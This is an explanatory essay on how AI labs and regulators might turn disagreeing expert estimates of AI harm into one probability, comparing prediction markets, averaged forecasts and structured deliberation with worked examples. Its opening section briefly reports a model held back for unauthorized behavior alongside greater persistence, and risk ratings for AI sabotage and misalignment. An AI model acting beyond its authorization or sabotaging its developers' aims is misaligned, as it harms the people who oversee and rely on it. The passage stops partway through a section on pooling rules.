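# Prediction Markets, Averaged Forecasts or Deliberation: How Labs and Regulators Can Put Probabilities on AI Risk

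## Three ways for an institution to reach one probability

A company that has built a new AI model must decide whether to release it, and a regulator may have to decide whether to demand more safeguards first. Both decisions depend partly on how likely the model is to cause serious harm, and experts often disagree about that. An institution has three main ways to combine their opinions into one probability. It can run a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if the harm happens. It can ask each expert for a probability and average the answers. Or it can have the experts debate the question under set rules and revise their estimates as they go.

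OpenAI faced such a decision in September 2026 and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers voiced concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behavior. Outsiders could not tell what the bar was. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, backed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but noted that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

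*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources at and around the two companies. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem of controlling the most advanced systems, while others want companies to stop training new ones. Better information might not settle this disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI risk.

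Institutions tend to report their verdicts in words. Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Readers can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. His estimate covers all AI over ten years, so it doesn't contradict the company's ratings, but only his includes a number that others could dispute or use in a calculation.

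Regulation is pushing AI developers to at least think in probabilities. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, risk estimation means assessing the probability and severity of every systemic risk a developer identifies, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter describe the Code, in *AI Act Documents*, as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Their chapter concerns the providers of the most advanced models. Such a developer still has to decide whose probability to report. The evidence behind a lab's judgment can be thin. Anthropic based one determination in early 2026 mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

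### From many credences to one

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, begin with three epidemiologists whose credences that the world will eradicate polio by 2030 are 20%, 60% and 70%. Pettigrew (2016), in *On the accuracy of group credences*, argues that such a list does not answer the question of what a group thinks. Someone who asks for a central bank committee's view on the chance of a recession wants one figure for the whole committee. That figure is a group credence, a single probability that an institution treats as its own and forms from its members' credences.

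A pooling rule is a formula that combines several people's probabilities into one. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) uses the example of three climate experts who assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 to a certain amount of warming. A plain average gives 0.5. If the panel trusts the most skeptical expert more and weights the three opinions 60%, 30% and 10%, the result is 0.4. Other rules average the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Countless formulas are possible, though some are plainly bad, such as one that lowers the group's probability when every member's has risen. Two honest panels with identical opinions can therefore report different probabilities if they use different rules.

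### Scoring a probability

An assessor who gives a harm a 10% chance hasn't necessarily made a mistake if it happens. Judging her takes many forecasts. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, about a tenth of the events she gives a 10% chance will happen.

Calibration alone is a weak test. Imagine 100 model releases, ten of which lead to an incident. A forecaster who says 10% every time is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, since she can't tell a dangerous release from a safe one. A colleague who says 50% for the ten that lead to an incident and ten others, and 0% for the remaining eighty, is equally well calibrated and would be much more helpful to whoever signs off on releases.

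The Brier score separates them. It is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, averaged over questions. Lower is better. A 10% forecast scores 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if the event fails to happen and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if it happens. Over the 100 releases the forecaster who always says 10% averages 0.09, and her colleague averages 0.05. (Some researchers add up the squared gaps for both outcomes, the event and its absence, which doubles every score. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, use a scale that runs from 0 to 2 in this way, so their figures need halving before anyone compares them with the ones here.)

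The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes an event has probability p and reports x, she assigns probability p to a penalty of (1 − x)² and probability 1 − p to a penalty of x². So her expected penalty is (x − p)² + p(1 − p). Her report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when x = p, so reporting a higher or lower probability than she believes makes her expected score worse.

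Scoring rules that look just as reasonable can lack this property. Pettigrew's example is a penalty equal to the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than its square. A forecaster who believes 10% expects a penalty of 0.18 if she reports 10%, but only 0.10 if she reports 0%. Anyone whose credence is below one half minimizes their expected penalty by reporting 0%, so this rule is a bad way to score people who assess the risk of disasters.

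Even a proper scoring rule gives forecasters little incentive to report honestly when probabilities are small. Someone who believes 2% and reports 0% worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0004. If she has any other reason to want a low number on record, that penalty will do little to deter her.

### What people do in each method

A basic prediction market contract is binary, paying $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Say the event is a serious security incident involving a new model within a year of release, and the contract trades at 30 cents. An engineer who puts the probability at 40% expects to gain 10 cents by buying. A colleague who puts it at 10% expects to gain by selling, since he receives 30 cents now and expects to pay out 10. Observers read the price as a probability of about 30%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, say this reading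 requires traders not to mind the risk of the bet and to value a dollar about as much if the event happens as if it doesn't, which is a lot to assume when the event is a catastrophe.

In an internal market, open only to staff or invited participants, people buy and sell such contracts whenever they think the price is off, using real money or a play currency. Their trades set a price that everyone can see and that can change at any moment, and nobody has to explain why it moved. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe a 2003 contract on whether John Poindexter, an official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, would lose his post by the end of August. Early trading put the chance at about 40%. On July 31 the price jumped to around 80 within minutes of reports citing Pentagon insiders, hours before the news was widely known. It slid back toward 50 during August, then closed at 96 on the day he submitted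 a letter of resignation. Someone watching only the price on July 31 would have learned very quickly that somebody had new information, but not what it was.

A prediction market also can't settle until someone has established whether the event happened, and *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) treats this as a severe limit on where markets are useful. The official decision on the outcome, called the question's resolution, can be contentious for AI harms because people may disagree about whether an incident was serious, or whether the model caused it or was merely involved.

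Averaging starts from a prediction poll, in which each participant states a probability, usually updates it as news comes in, and is scored on their own forecast after the question resolves. In an example from Atanasov and colleagues, one forecaster says 40% and another 10%. The organizers combine the two, perhaps with a weighted average or a more elaborate statistical model. An equal-weight average is 25%. Anyone with the forecasts and the rule for combining them can recompute the result and see how far apart the forecasts were, which a market price does not show. The organizers see every participant's forecast, but participants may not see one another's.

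Poll members also have different incentives from traders. For an earlier paper, *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov's group randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls and had them forecast 261 events. The group ranked traders on earnings and poll members on Brier scores. A trader can bet heavily on one question and skip the rest, so one bet may account for much of her ranking, whereas no single question can have that much effect on a Brier score.

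Structured deliberation has people exchange reasons as well as numbers, under rules meant mainly to stop the most senior or most confident person from deciding the result. In the Delphi method, participants send in anonymous estimates, a facilitator circulates the group's answers and the reasons for them, and everyone estimates again, over several rounds. If the participants still disagree at the end, as they often do, the group needs a pooling rule for the final round. The method's benefit is that participants learn why their colleagues disagree with them. Dietrich and List note that discussion can remove differences in what members know and which possibilities they have thought of. An assessor who says 1% may not have heard about the test result that led a colleague to say 40%.

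Real programs mix these methods. The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, put its best forecasters in teams that could share information. It scored them individually and as teams, then combined their probabilities by formula. It is fair to call this averaging, but the forecasters had discussed the questions a good deal beforehand.

### Summarizing beliefs or estimating the truth

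A group credence can summarize what the members believe, or it can be the best estimate of the truth that the group's information allows. Arguments about method make no progress when each side has a different aim in mind.

Pettigrew illustrates the gap between summarizing opinions and estimating the truth with a story about two historians. Jonathan and Josie work in different archives, and each knows that a certain pair of documents, one in each archive, would prove a controversial theory. Each finds the document in their own archive but thinks it very unlikely that the other has done the same. Suppose, for illustration, that each gives the other's success a 5% chance and so gives the theory about 5%. Any sensible average of their probabilities is also 5%. That summarizes their opinions exactly but is a very poor estimate of the truth, because together they hold conclusive evidence, and one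 conversation would make both nearly certain of the theory.

A market can also estimate the truth well but reveal little about what most of the staff think, as when one well-informed trader with a large budget moves the price to the right level. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that a market's median expectation is not the same as the median expectation of the people in it. Dietrich and List describe the same tension in terms of weights. A group that wants to represent its members fairly has reason to count every opinion equally, whereas one that wants to track the truth has reason to give most of the weight to its most competent members.

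Which aim matters depends on who needs the probability. A regulator who suspects that managers are overruling their safety staff wants an accurate summary of what the staff believe, even if the staff are wrong. Managers deciding whether to release a model want the best estimate they can get, and may not care whose opinion it resembles. Neither aim requires anyone to change their mind, since, as Dietrich and List point out, members can keep their own opinions and use the collective one only when they act for the group.

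### Five assessors

Suppose five assessors have studied the same model and put the chance of a serious harm within a year of release at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. Extra safeguards would cost $80 million and prevent the harm, which would cost $1 billion. On a simple expected-cost calculation, the safeguards are worth buying if the chance of harm is above 8%, so three of the assessors would skip them and two would buy them. The institution needs one probability, and different methods of combining these five give results far enough apart to change whether it buys the safeguards.

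Waiting to see who was right would not help much. If the harm does not occur within the year, the assessor who said 1% gets the best Brier score of the five, 0.0001, and the one who said 40% gets the worst, 0.16. If the harm occurs, the order reverses, and the 40% assessor scores 0.36 while the 1% assessor scores 0.98. On a single question, the best score always goes to the highest or lowest forecast, so the assessors in between can show their accuracy only over many questions.

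Advocates of prediction markets, averaged forecasts and deliberation disagree about what the resulting number means. A market price reflects the odds at which people will bet, an average summarizes a list of opinions, and a panel's agreed figure is one its members can be asked to defend. It's not obvious that all three should be called probabilities, or that an institution should act on them in the same way.

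The three methods also differ in coherence, meaning how well their estimates obey the rules of probability. An institution that puts 5% on a harm within one year and 3% on the same harm within two years has contradicted itself, and two committees working separately could easily produce such a pair. In principle, a bettor could exploit the contradiction, but people dispute whether that should worry a regulator, which doesn't take bets.

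Researchers have compared the accuracy of markets and polls directly, but the tournament that Atanasov and colleagues studied ran in seasons of about nine months and asked about geopolitical events. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI forecasting still lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check anyone's calibration. The method that does best on elections and treaties might also do best on rare harms from new technology, but no one has shown this.

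The remaining disagreement is about incentives. Fortune reported that Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. The people with the best information about a model therefore often have a stake in its release, which can influence their judgment differently under each method. A trader may hesitate to bid up a contract on a disaster when her colleagues can see the price. On a panel, a member may have to give an estimate of 40% aloud in front of the person who set the launch date.

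## Internal prediction markets and what their prices mean

Advocates of internal markets think that betting draws out information that would never come up in a meeting. In an AI company, one engineer has run the safety tests on a new model, another knows which fixes the team skipped, and a sales manager knows what customers plan to do with it. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, similarly argued that no planner can know all the facts needed to run an economy, because they exist only as scattered and often contradictory pieces of knowledge held by many people. Hayek thought markets get around this because people act on what they know, and their buying and selling moves a price that everyone else can see.

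The economist Robin Hanson wanted to create markets solely to collect information. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, argues that traders have a reason to be honest because they lose money on false claims. They choose the questions on which they think they know more than other people, and they lose money if they have overrated themselves. Nobody has to decide in advance who the experts are, which is an advantage over a weighted average, where somebody must set the weights.

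Prediction markets also have advantages inside an organization. An engineer who sees a bad test result on Monday can buy contracts immediately, while the risk committee may not meet until Thursday. She can stake $500 if she has read the test logs closely, or $5 if she has only heard a rumor. She can also contradict a vice president without speaking up publicly, provided the company hides who is trading.

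All this gives people reasons to trade well, but it doesn't explain how to read the resulting price. If a contract on a serious harm trades at 20 cents, the staff don't necessarily think there is a 20% chance of that harm. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, showed that the price can differ from what traders believe on average, even when every trader behaves sensibly.

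### Traders who ignore risk

Manski assumes that traders are risk-neutral, so they care only about their expected winnings and don't mind the chance of losing everything. Each has a fixed budget and takes the price as given. One contract pays $1 if the harm happens, and an opposite contract pays $1 if it doesn't. If the first costs p, the second must cost 1 − p, since buying both guarantees a $1 payout.

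If a trader believes the chance of harm is q, and q is higher than the price p, she expects each dollar she spends on the harm contract to return q/p dollars, which is more than a dollar. She expects each dollar spent on the opposite contract to return (1 − q)/(1 − p) dollars, which is less than a dollar. So she puts her whole budget into the harm contract, whether her belief is one point above the price or fifty. Traders whose belief is below p put their whole budgets into the opposite contract.

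Now let S be the share of all the money that belongs to people whose beliefs are above p, and let M be the total amount of money. They buy SM/p harm contracts, and the rest buy (1 − S)M/(1 − p) opposite contracts. Every harm contract needs an opposite contract to match it, so the two quantities have to be equal:

S/p = (1 − S)/(1 − p), and therefore S = p.

The price equals the share of the money held by people who put the probability of the harm above the price. At 30 cents, people who think the probability is above 30% hold 30% of the money. Only one price can fit, because as the price rises, fewer people have beliefs above it.

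If the five assessors who put the chance of serious harm at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40% each have $100 to bet, the price settles at 20 cents. Only the 40% assessor thinks the chance is above 20%, and she holds a fifth of the money. She buys 500 contracts at 20 cents, and the other four each buy 125 opposite contracts at 80 cents, which also makes 500.

Four of the five assessors think the chance is 10% or less, and the mean belief is 11.6%. The price stays at 20 cents as long as the most worried assessor's estimate is above 20%. The mean would be 7.8% if her estimate were 21%, and 22.6% if it were 95%.

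Manski works out how far the mean belief can be from the price. At a price of p, a share p of traders in his model have beliefs above the price. The mean is highest when those traders are certain of the harm and everyone else is just below the price, which makes it close to p × 1 + (1 − p) × p, or 2p − p². It is lowest when those traders are just above the price and everyone else thinks the harm impossible, which makes it close to p × p, or p². A price of 50 cents is therefore compatible with any mean belief between 25% and 75%.

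The range shrinks in absolute terms as the price approaches zero, and Manski concludes that very low and very high prices are informative. But it remains wide in relative terms, which matters when the question is whether a risk is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. A price of 1 cent is compatible with any mean belief between 0.01% and 1.99%, a roughly 200-fold range. The bounds can still help with a decision, because a price below about 4 cents would guarantee that the mean belief was under the 8% at which the extra safeguards become worth buying, and a price above about 28 cents would guarantee that it was over. At prices in between, including the 20 cents that the five assessors produce, the mean belief could be on either side of 8%.

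Traders may learn from the price. Manski shows that their beliefs can shift without changing the price if they move only partway toward it. If each of the five assessors moves halfway toward 20%, their mean belief rises from 11.6% to 15.8% and the contract still trades at 20 cents.

The price can also fail to reflect news. Suppose a new test result leads everyone to double their odds of harm. The 10% assessor moves to about 18% and the 40% assessor to 57%, but still only one person is above 20%, so the price doesn't move. With more traders it would move, but Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) found in *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs in Prediction Markets* that the price reacts too little to information when traders can invest only limited amounts. Traders can respond at once, as advocates say, but the size of the price change may mislead observers.

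### Traders who protect their money

Few people would bet everything they have on a one-point disagreement with the market price. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) replied to Manski with a model in which traders become more careful as they stake more. *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* (Gjerstad, 2004) had reached the same main result independently. Both papers use logarithmic utility, under which a trader cares about percentage changes in wealth, so she would gain as much satisfaction from doubling her money as she would lose from halving it.

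A trader with wealth y and belief q buys x harm contracts at price p. She ends up with y + x(1 − p) if the harm happens and y − xp if it doesn't. She picks x to maximize

q ln(y + x(1 − p)) + (1 − q) ln(y − xp).

Setting the derivative to zero and solving gives

x = y(q − p) / (p(1 − p)).

If x is negative, she sells. Her bet now grows in proportion to the gap between her belief and the price, and in proportion to her wealth. For the market to clear, purchases and sales must cancel out, so the sum of y(q − p) over all traders must be zero. It follows that

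p = (sum of y × q) / (sum of y).

The price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. It equals the plain average if all traders have the same wealth or if wealth is uncorrelated with beliefs. For the five assessors with $100 each, the price is 11.6 cents. If the 40% assessor holds half the money and the others split the rest equally, the price is 0.5 × 40 + 0.125 × (1 + 2 + 5 + 10) = 22.25 cents.

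This answers Manski only if traders have roughly this attitude to risk. *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (He and Treich, 2017) proves that logarithmic utility is the only kind of utility for which the price equals the mean belief whatever the pattern of beliefs. An earlier working paper, *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Prediction Market Accuracy* (He and Treich, 2012), also covers traders with constant absolute risk aversion, whose willingness to make a $100 bet doesn't depend on how rich they are. With these traders, the price is a geometric pool of beliefs, which for a yes-or-no question means averaging the logarithms of the odds. A lone high estimate has much less influence on this price than on the mean, and the five assessors' beliefs would give a price of 5.7 cents.

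| Traders' attitude to risk | Price if all five have equal money | Price if the 40% assessor has half the money |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 20 cents | 40 cents |
| Logarithmic utility | 11.6 cents | 22.25 cents |
| Constant absolute risk aversion | 5.7 cents | 5.7 cents |

In the top right case, the richest assessor keeps buying until the price reaches her own belief. Wealth makes no difference in the bottom row, because those traders bet the same amount whether they are rich or poor. The five people have the same opinions about the model in all three rows, yet an institution that read the price as a probability and applied the 8% rule would buy the safeguards in the first two rows and skip them in the third.

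### How big the gap is, and where

Wolfers and Zitzewitz think the gap between price and mean belief is usually small, and for ordinary questions they make a good case. They simulated traders with a range of attitudes to risk whose beliefs were spread evenly over 10 percentage points. Prices typically came within a point of the mean belief, though the gap was larger for risk-neutral traders. Doubling the spread widened the gaps, but they stayed small for the usual estimates of risk aversion. They call Manski's model a worst case. They also looked at the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, when a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents and 62% of people polled thought Bush the likelier winner. They inferred a mean belief between about 54% and 59% under every attitude to risk and every distribution of opinion they assumed.

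The direction of the error depends on how cautious the traders are. Gjerstad proved that when beliefs are spread symmetrically around their mean, risk-neutral traders and traders a little less cautious than logarithmic ones produce prices between the mean and 50 cents. Traders more cautious than logarithmic ones produce prices further from 50 cents than the mean is. Using levels of risk aversion estimated in another study, Gjerstad found that the price was within a cent of the mean belief in one set of cases, where mean beliefs ran from 30% to 70%. People who assess the risk of AI catastrophe mostly give far lower numbers.

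Wolfers and Zitzewitz found the largest differences between price and mean belief near $0 and $1. They warn that forecasts may be worse there, as well as when beliefs are widely dispersed or when something limits trading. An internal market on a rare AI harm could easily have all three problems. Beliefs about rare harms are also lopsided, because estimates can fall much further above 2% than below it, and lopsided beliefs can reverse the direction of the error. In an example from He and Treich's working paper, three quarters of traders believe 10% and the rest believe 90%. These traders are less cautious than traders with logarithmic utility, so under Gjerstad's result for symmetric beliefs the price would be above the mean of 30%, but it is 27.2 cents.

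Staff may also have a financial stake in the event outside the market, though Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume that they don't. He and Treich's 2017 paper works out what happens if everyone has logarithmic utility and the same outside stake. Employees who think the chance of a disaster is 5% on average, and who would each lose company shares worth half their wealth if it happened, would buy disaster contracts partly as insurance. By He and Treich's formula, the price would be about 9.5 cents, nearly double the 5 cents that matches their average belief. Employees who would gain from the event would push the price the other way. These effects would occur at a lab that pays its staff in equity even if nobody tried to manipulate the market.

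Laboratory experiments give less support to this theory of risk attitudes than one might expect. In *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?*, Mantovani and Filippin measured people's risk aversion, grouped them into markets by it, and gave them private clues about which of two equally likely states was true. Risk aversion made no significant difference to prices. Prices came closer to the average belief when people traded continuously and could see each other's offers than when they submitted orders for a single auction. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Risk aversion and information aggregation in binary‐asset markets* (Filippin and Mantovani, 2023), prices also didn't vary with risk aversion and stayed close to what risk-neutral traders would produce. Prices reflected only part of the information held by the more cautious traders.

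So nobody can correct the price with a standard figure for the staff's attitude to risk. Mantovani and Filippin also found that people moved their beliefs toward the price rather than the truth, and that the people with the best clues moved away from the truth. In a lab, the only engineer who has seen a worrying test result might look at the market and decide she is overreacting.

### Predicting well without matching anyone's average

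In Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean*, the economist Alex Tabarrok agreed with Manski that the price isn't the traders' mean belief, but thought nobody had claimed it was. He said proponents claim that the price is a good predictor of the event, perhaps the best one available, and that Manski hadn't shown that another way of combining the same information would do better.

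That's a fair reply on behalf of managers, but it doesn't answer a regulator who wants to know what the safety staff believe. It also makes the argument empirical, since a price valued only for predicting well has to be judged on its record of predictions. Public markets already show one persistent error.

Gamblers have known a version of this for decades at racetracks, where horses with long odds win less often than their prices suggest and favorites win more often. Economists call this the favorite-longshot bias. Manski notes that in 1977 Mukhtar Ali derived the same price condition for betting on two-horse races and suggested it as an explanation for the bias. The five assessors' risk-neutral price fits the pattern, since it is 20 cents for an event they give an 11.6% chance on average. Gjerstad's result extends the explanation to traders who are somewhat risk-averse, so it does not require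 gamblers who enjoy risk.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, looked for the bias in 353 million trades on two public exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket. Prices were generally too close to 50 cents when the event was more than a month away, and in political markets they were almost always too close, however far away the event was. A political contract at 70 cents a week before resolution corresponded to a chance of about 83%. The same correction applied to a 10-cent contract gives a chance just under 2%, so taking that price at face value would overstate the risk fivefold. In weather markets, prices were too extreme in the last two days.

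Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, and many estimates of AI catastrophe fall in the excluded range. There is also reason to expect problems at long horizons because traders must lock up money for years, which *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) addresses. Prices on real exchanges also reflect factors other than beliefs. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) lists trading fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, and outdated quotes.

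A price can predict well only if the people who know something have enough money to move it. Suppose four assessors think the chance of harm is 5%, and a fifth, who has just read an incident report, puts it at 99%. With equal budgets and logarithmic utility, the price is 23.8 cents, well above 5 but far below 99. If the fifth assessor had nine tenths of the money, it would be about 90 cents. The others might learn from the jump in the price, but if they stick to their own beliefs, her knowledge counts only in proportion to her budget. Siemroth's model also lets traders choose how much effort to put into gathering information. In a numerical example, the forecast bias was about 10 percentage points smaller on average than in a model like Manski's, where traders have fixed beliefs.

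### How betting moves money to better forecasters

Repeated betting can shift money toward traders with more accurate beliefs. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, study traders who follow the Kelly criterion, which sets the size of each bet so that wealth grows as fast as possible over many bets. When the price is p, a Kelly bettor who believes the probability is q bets (q − p)/(1 − p) of her wealth on the event if q is higher than p, or (p − q)/p against it if q is lower. This is equivalent to maximizing logarithmic utility, so the price is again the wealth-weighted mean of traders' beliefs.

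With $100 each and a price of 11.6 cents, the 40% assessor stakes about $32 on the harm, and the 1% assessor stakes about $91 against it, since she sees a nearly certain return of 13%. When the question resolves, each trader's wealth is multiplied by q/p if the harm happened and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it didn't, where q is the trader's probability and p is the price. If the model causes no harm, the 40% assessor drops to about $68 and the 1% assessor rises to $112. If it does cause harm, the 40% assessor has $345 and the 1% assessor has less than $9.

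Suppose the company then asks the same question about its next model, and nobody's opinion has changed. The price opens at 9.2 cents after a harmless release and at 29.8 cents after a harmful one. The prices differ only because the money is distributed differently among the traders.

Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that these factors are exactly Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. If a trader's share of the wealth is treated as the probability that she is the right person to trust, the market updates that probability correctly after each result. They also prove a bound on the market's log loss, which penalizes a forecaster by −ln(x) when she gave probability x to what happened. Over any sequence of questions, even if an adversary picks the outcomes, the market's total log loss is at most ln(1/w) higher than the best trader's, where w is her starting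 share of the wealth.

For five traders who start with equal money, ln(1/w) is ln 5, or about 1.6. Spread over 100 questions, that's a negligible 0.016 each. On a single question, it equals the whole penalty for giving a 20% chance to something that happened, so the guarantee is nearly useless. A company that releases two or three major models a year will mostly see prices that reflect how it initially divided the money among traders.

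Rare harms make this worse, because years are likely to pass without one. If the five assessors bet on five releases in a row and none causes harm, the price for the sixth is about 4.7 cents, well below the 8% at which the safeguards become worthwhile. By then the 40% assessor holds about 2% of the money. She may deserve to lose that much, but if her real worry is that the danger grows with each generation of models, she has lost most of her influence just when it would matter.

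Cautious people often bet only a fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that someone who bets half of it behaves like a full Kelly bettor whose belief lies halfway between her own and the market price. Each person's weight in the price then depends on her confidence as well as her wealth. This is a reasonable way to give better-informed people more influence, provided they are also the more confident ones.

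### Why a small market needs a subsidy

In theory, rational people often shouldn't trade in a market without outside money, because every dollar that one trader wins comes from another. Say an engineer offers to buy harm contracts at 20 cents and a colleague accepts. His acceptance is evidence that he knows something she doesn't, so she should wonder whether she still wants the trade. Hanson draws on a 1982 result by Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey, now called the no-trade theorem. Once people have hedged the risks they wanted to, they shouldn't bet against each other on private information, because each can work out that the other would only accept a bet in their own favor. People do bet in practice, which Hanson attributes to irrationality or a wish to show off expertise. A company can't rely on either to get people trading on a dull question about model safety.

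In a small market, there may be nobody to trade with. If one person knows about a flaw and her colleagues know they are uninformed, they will refuse to trade with her and the price will never reflect what she knows. *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (2010) describes how traders go where others are already trading, which makes it hard for a market with few traders to attract more.

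Hanson's solution is to have the institution pay for the information. His logarithmic market scoring rule is an automated market maker, a program that always stands ready to trade. It displays a current probability, and anyone can change it at any time. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, defines the payment when the question resolves. A person who moved the probability of the actual outcome from "old" to "new" receives

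b × ln(new / old),

where b is an amount of money that the institution chooses. If she made the actual outcome look less likely, the payment is negative and she owes money, so she has to put down a deposit first. She can't change the old number. All she can affect is the new one, and the logarithm is a proper scoring rule, so a risk-neutral trader does best by moving the probability to what she believes.

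Suppose b is $1,000 and the company starts the market at 5%. An assessor who thinks the probability is 40% moves the price there. If the harm happens, she gains 1,000 × ln(0.40/0.05), about $2,079. If it doesn't, she loses 1,000 × ln(0.95/0.60), about $460. By her own estimate, she expects to gain $556. The program has in effect sold her 2,539 contracts at an average of 18 cents, with the price rising from 5 cents for the first to 40 for the last, so she didn't need another trader to bet against her.

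A colleague who believes 10% then moves the number down to 10%. He pays $1,386 if the harm happens and receives $405 if it doesn't. If it happens, the company owes the first trader $2,079 and collects $1,386 from the second, a net cost of $693. That equals 1,000 × ln(0.10/0.05), the payment for a single move from 5% to 10%. The intermediate steps always cancel out, so the company's cost depends only on the starting and final probabilities, however many people trade in between.

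This caps the company's loss. With n outcomes that start out equally likely, the company can lose at most b × ln(n), which is $693 for a yes-or-no question starting at 50% with b set at $1,000. If the question starts at 5% instead, the company loses 1,000 × ln(1/0.05), about $2,996, if traders become certain of the harm and it happens. It loses only $51 if they become certain that the harm won't happen and it doesn't. If the company's own 5% estimate is right, its expected loss is at most about $199. Even with b in the thousands, these losses are small next to the cost of a model release.

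The market maker pays people very little for correcting small probabilities. If the market is at 5% and a trader has good reason to believe 2%, moving the price there earns her an expected $12 with b at $1,000, and she would lose $916 if the harm happened. Few people will spend a day reading test logs for that. The institution can raise b, which increases the reward, the possible loss and the cost of manipulating the price.

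The subsidy doesn't go only to people who do research. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that part of the market maker's loss goes to informed traders who correct a stale price. After a public announcement, those traders could be whoever reads the news first.

The final price from this mechanism can also depend on the order of trades. In the example above, the market ended at 10% because the person who believed 10% traded last. If the two had traded in the opposite order, it would have ended at 40%. Hanson expects people to keep adjusting the price until nobody wants to take on more risk to change it, and the order should matter less when many traders return repeatedly. With three participants who each trade once, the price may be just the last trader's opinion.

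## Averaging individual forecasts

A market among the five assessors can settle anywhere from 5.7 to 40 cents, depending on how much money each of them has and their attitude to risk. Averaging their stated probabilities removes both influences. They said 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%, so the mean is 11.6%, which is also the price that traders with equal money and logarithmic utility would reach.

Equal weighting helps the assessor who said 40% the most. In a betting market, five harmless releases would leave her with about 2% of the money and almost no influence on the next price, but in the average she still counts for a fifth. So does a colleague who dislikes gambling or has no time to watch a price all day.

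The spread of opinion also stays visible. If all five assessors had said 11.6%, the mean would be the same, but all of them would buy the extra safeguards, whereas three would skip them given their actual forecasts.

Anyone can also check the weights. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes an expert's weight as a measure of how much the person combining the forecasts trusts that expert. A regulator who thinks a lab trusted the wrong people can recalculate the forecast with different weights. In a market, the weights depend on who has money and how boldly they bet, and nobody records them.

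### What averaging guarantees

People often say that averaging works because errors cancel. Part of that is simple algebra. Let the forecasts be x₁ to xₙ, let m be their mean, and let y be the outcome, 1 or 0. Each forecaster's error splits into two parts:

xᵢ − y = (xᵢ − m) + (m − y).

Square both sides and average over the forecasters. The cross term drops out because the deviations from the mean add up to zero, which leaves

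average of (xᵢ − y)² = (m − y)² + average of (xᵢ − m)².

The left side is the forecasters' average Brier score on the question, and the first term on the right is the Brier score of the mean forecast. The last term is the variance of the forecasts, which can't be negative. So the mean forecast never scores worse than the forecasters' average score, and it scores better whenever they disagree. This holds however the question resolves, even if the forecasters are incompetent.

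If the model causes no harm, the five assessors' average score is 0.0346 and their mean forecast scores 0.0135. If it does cause harm, their average score is 0.8026 and the mean forecast scores 0.7815. In both cases, the mean forecast improves on the average score by 0.0211, which is the variance of the five forecasts.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If no harm occurs, four of the five assessors score better than the mean forecast, and the guarantee holds only because the 40% forecast worsens the average score. It also doesn't show that an institution's forecasters are any good, only that their mean will do at least as well, on average, as one of them picked at random.

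### Three pooling rules

A linear pool is a weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities. The mean is the simplest linear pool because it weights all forecasts equally. The median is the middle forecast when the forecasts are in order, here 5%.

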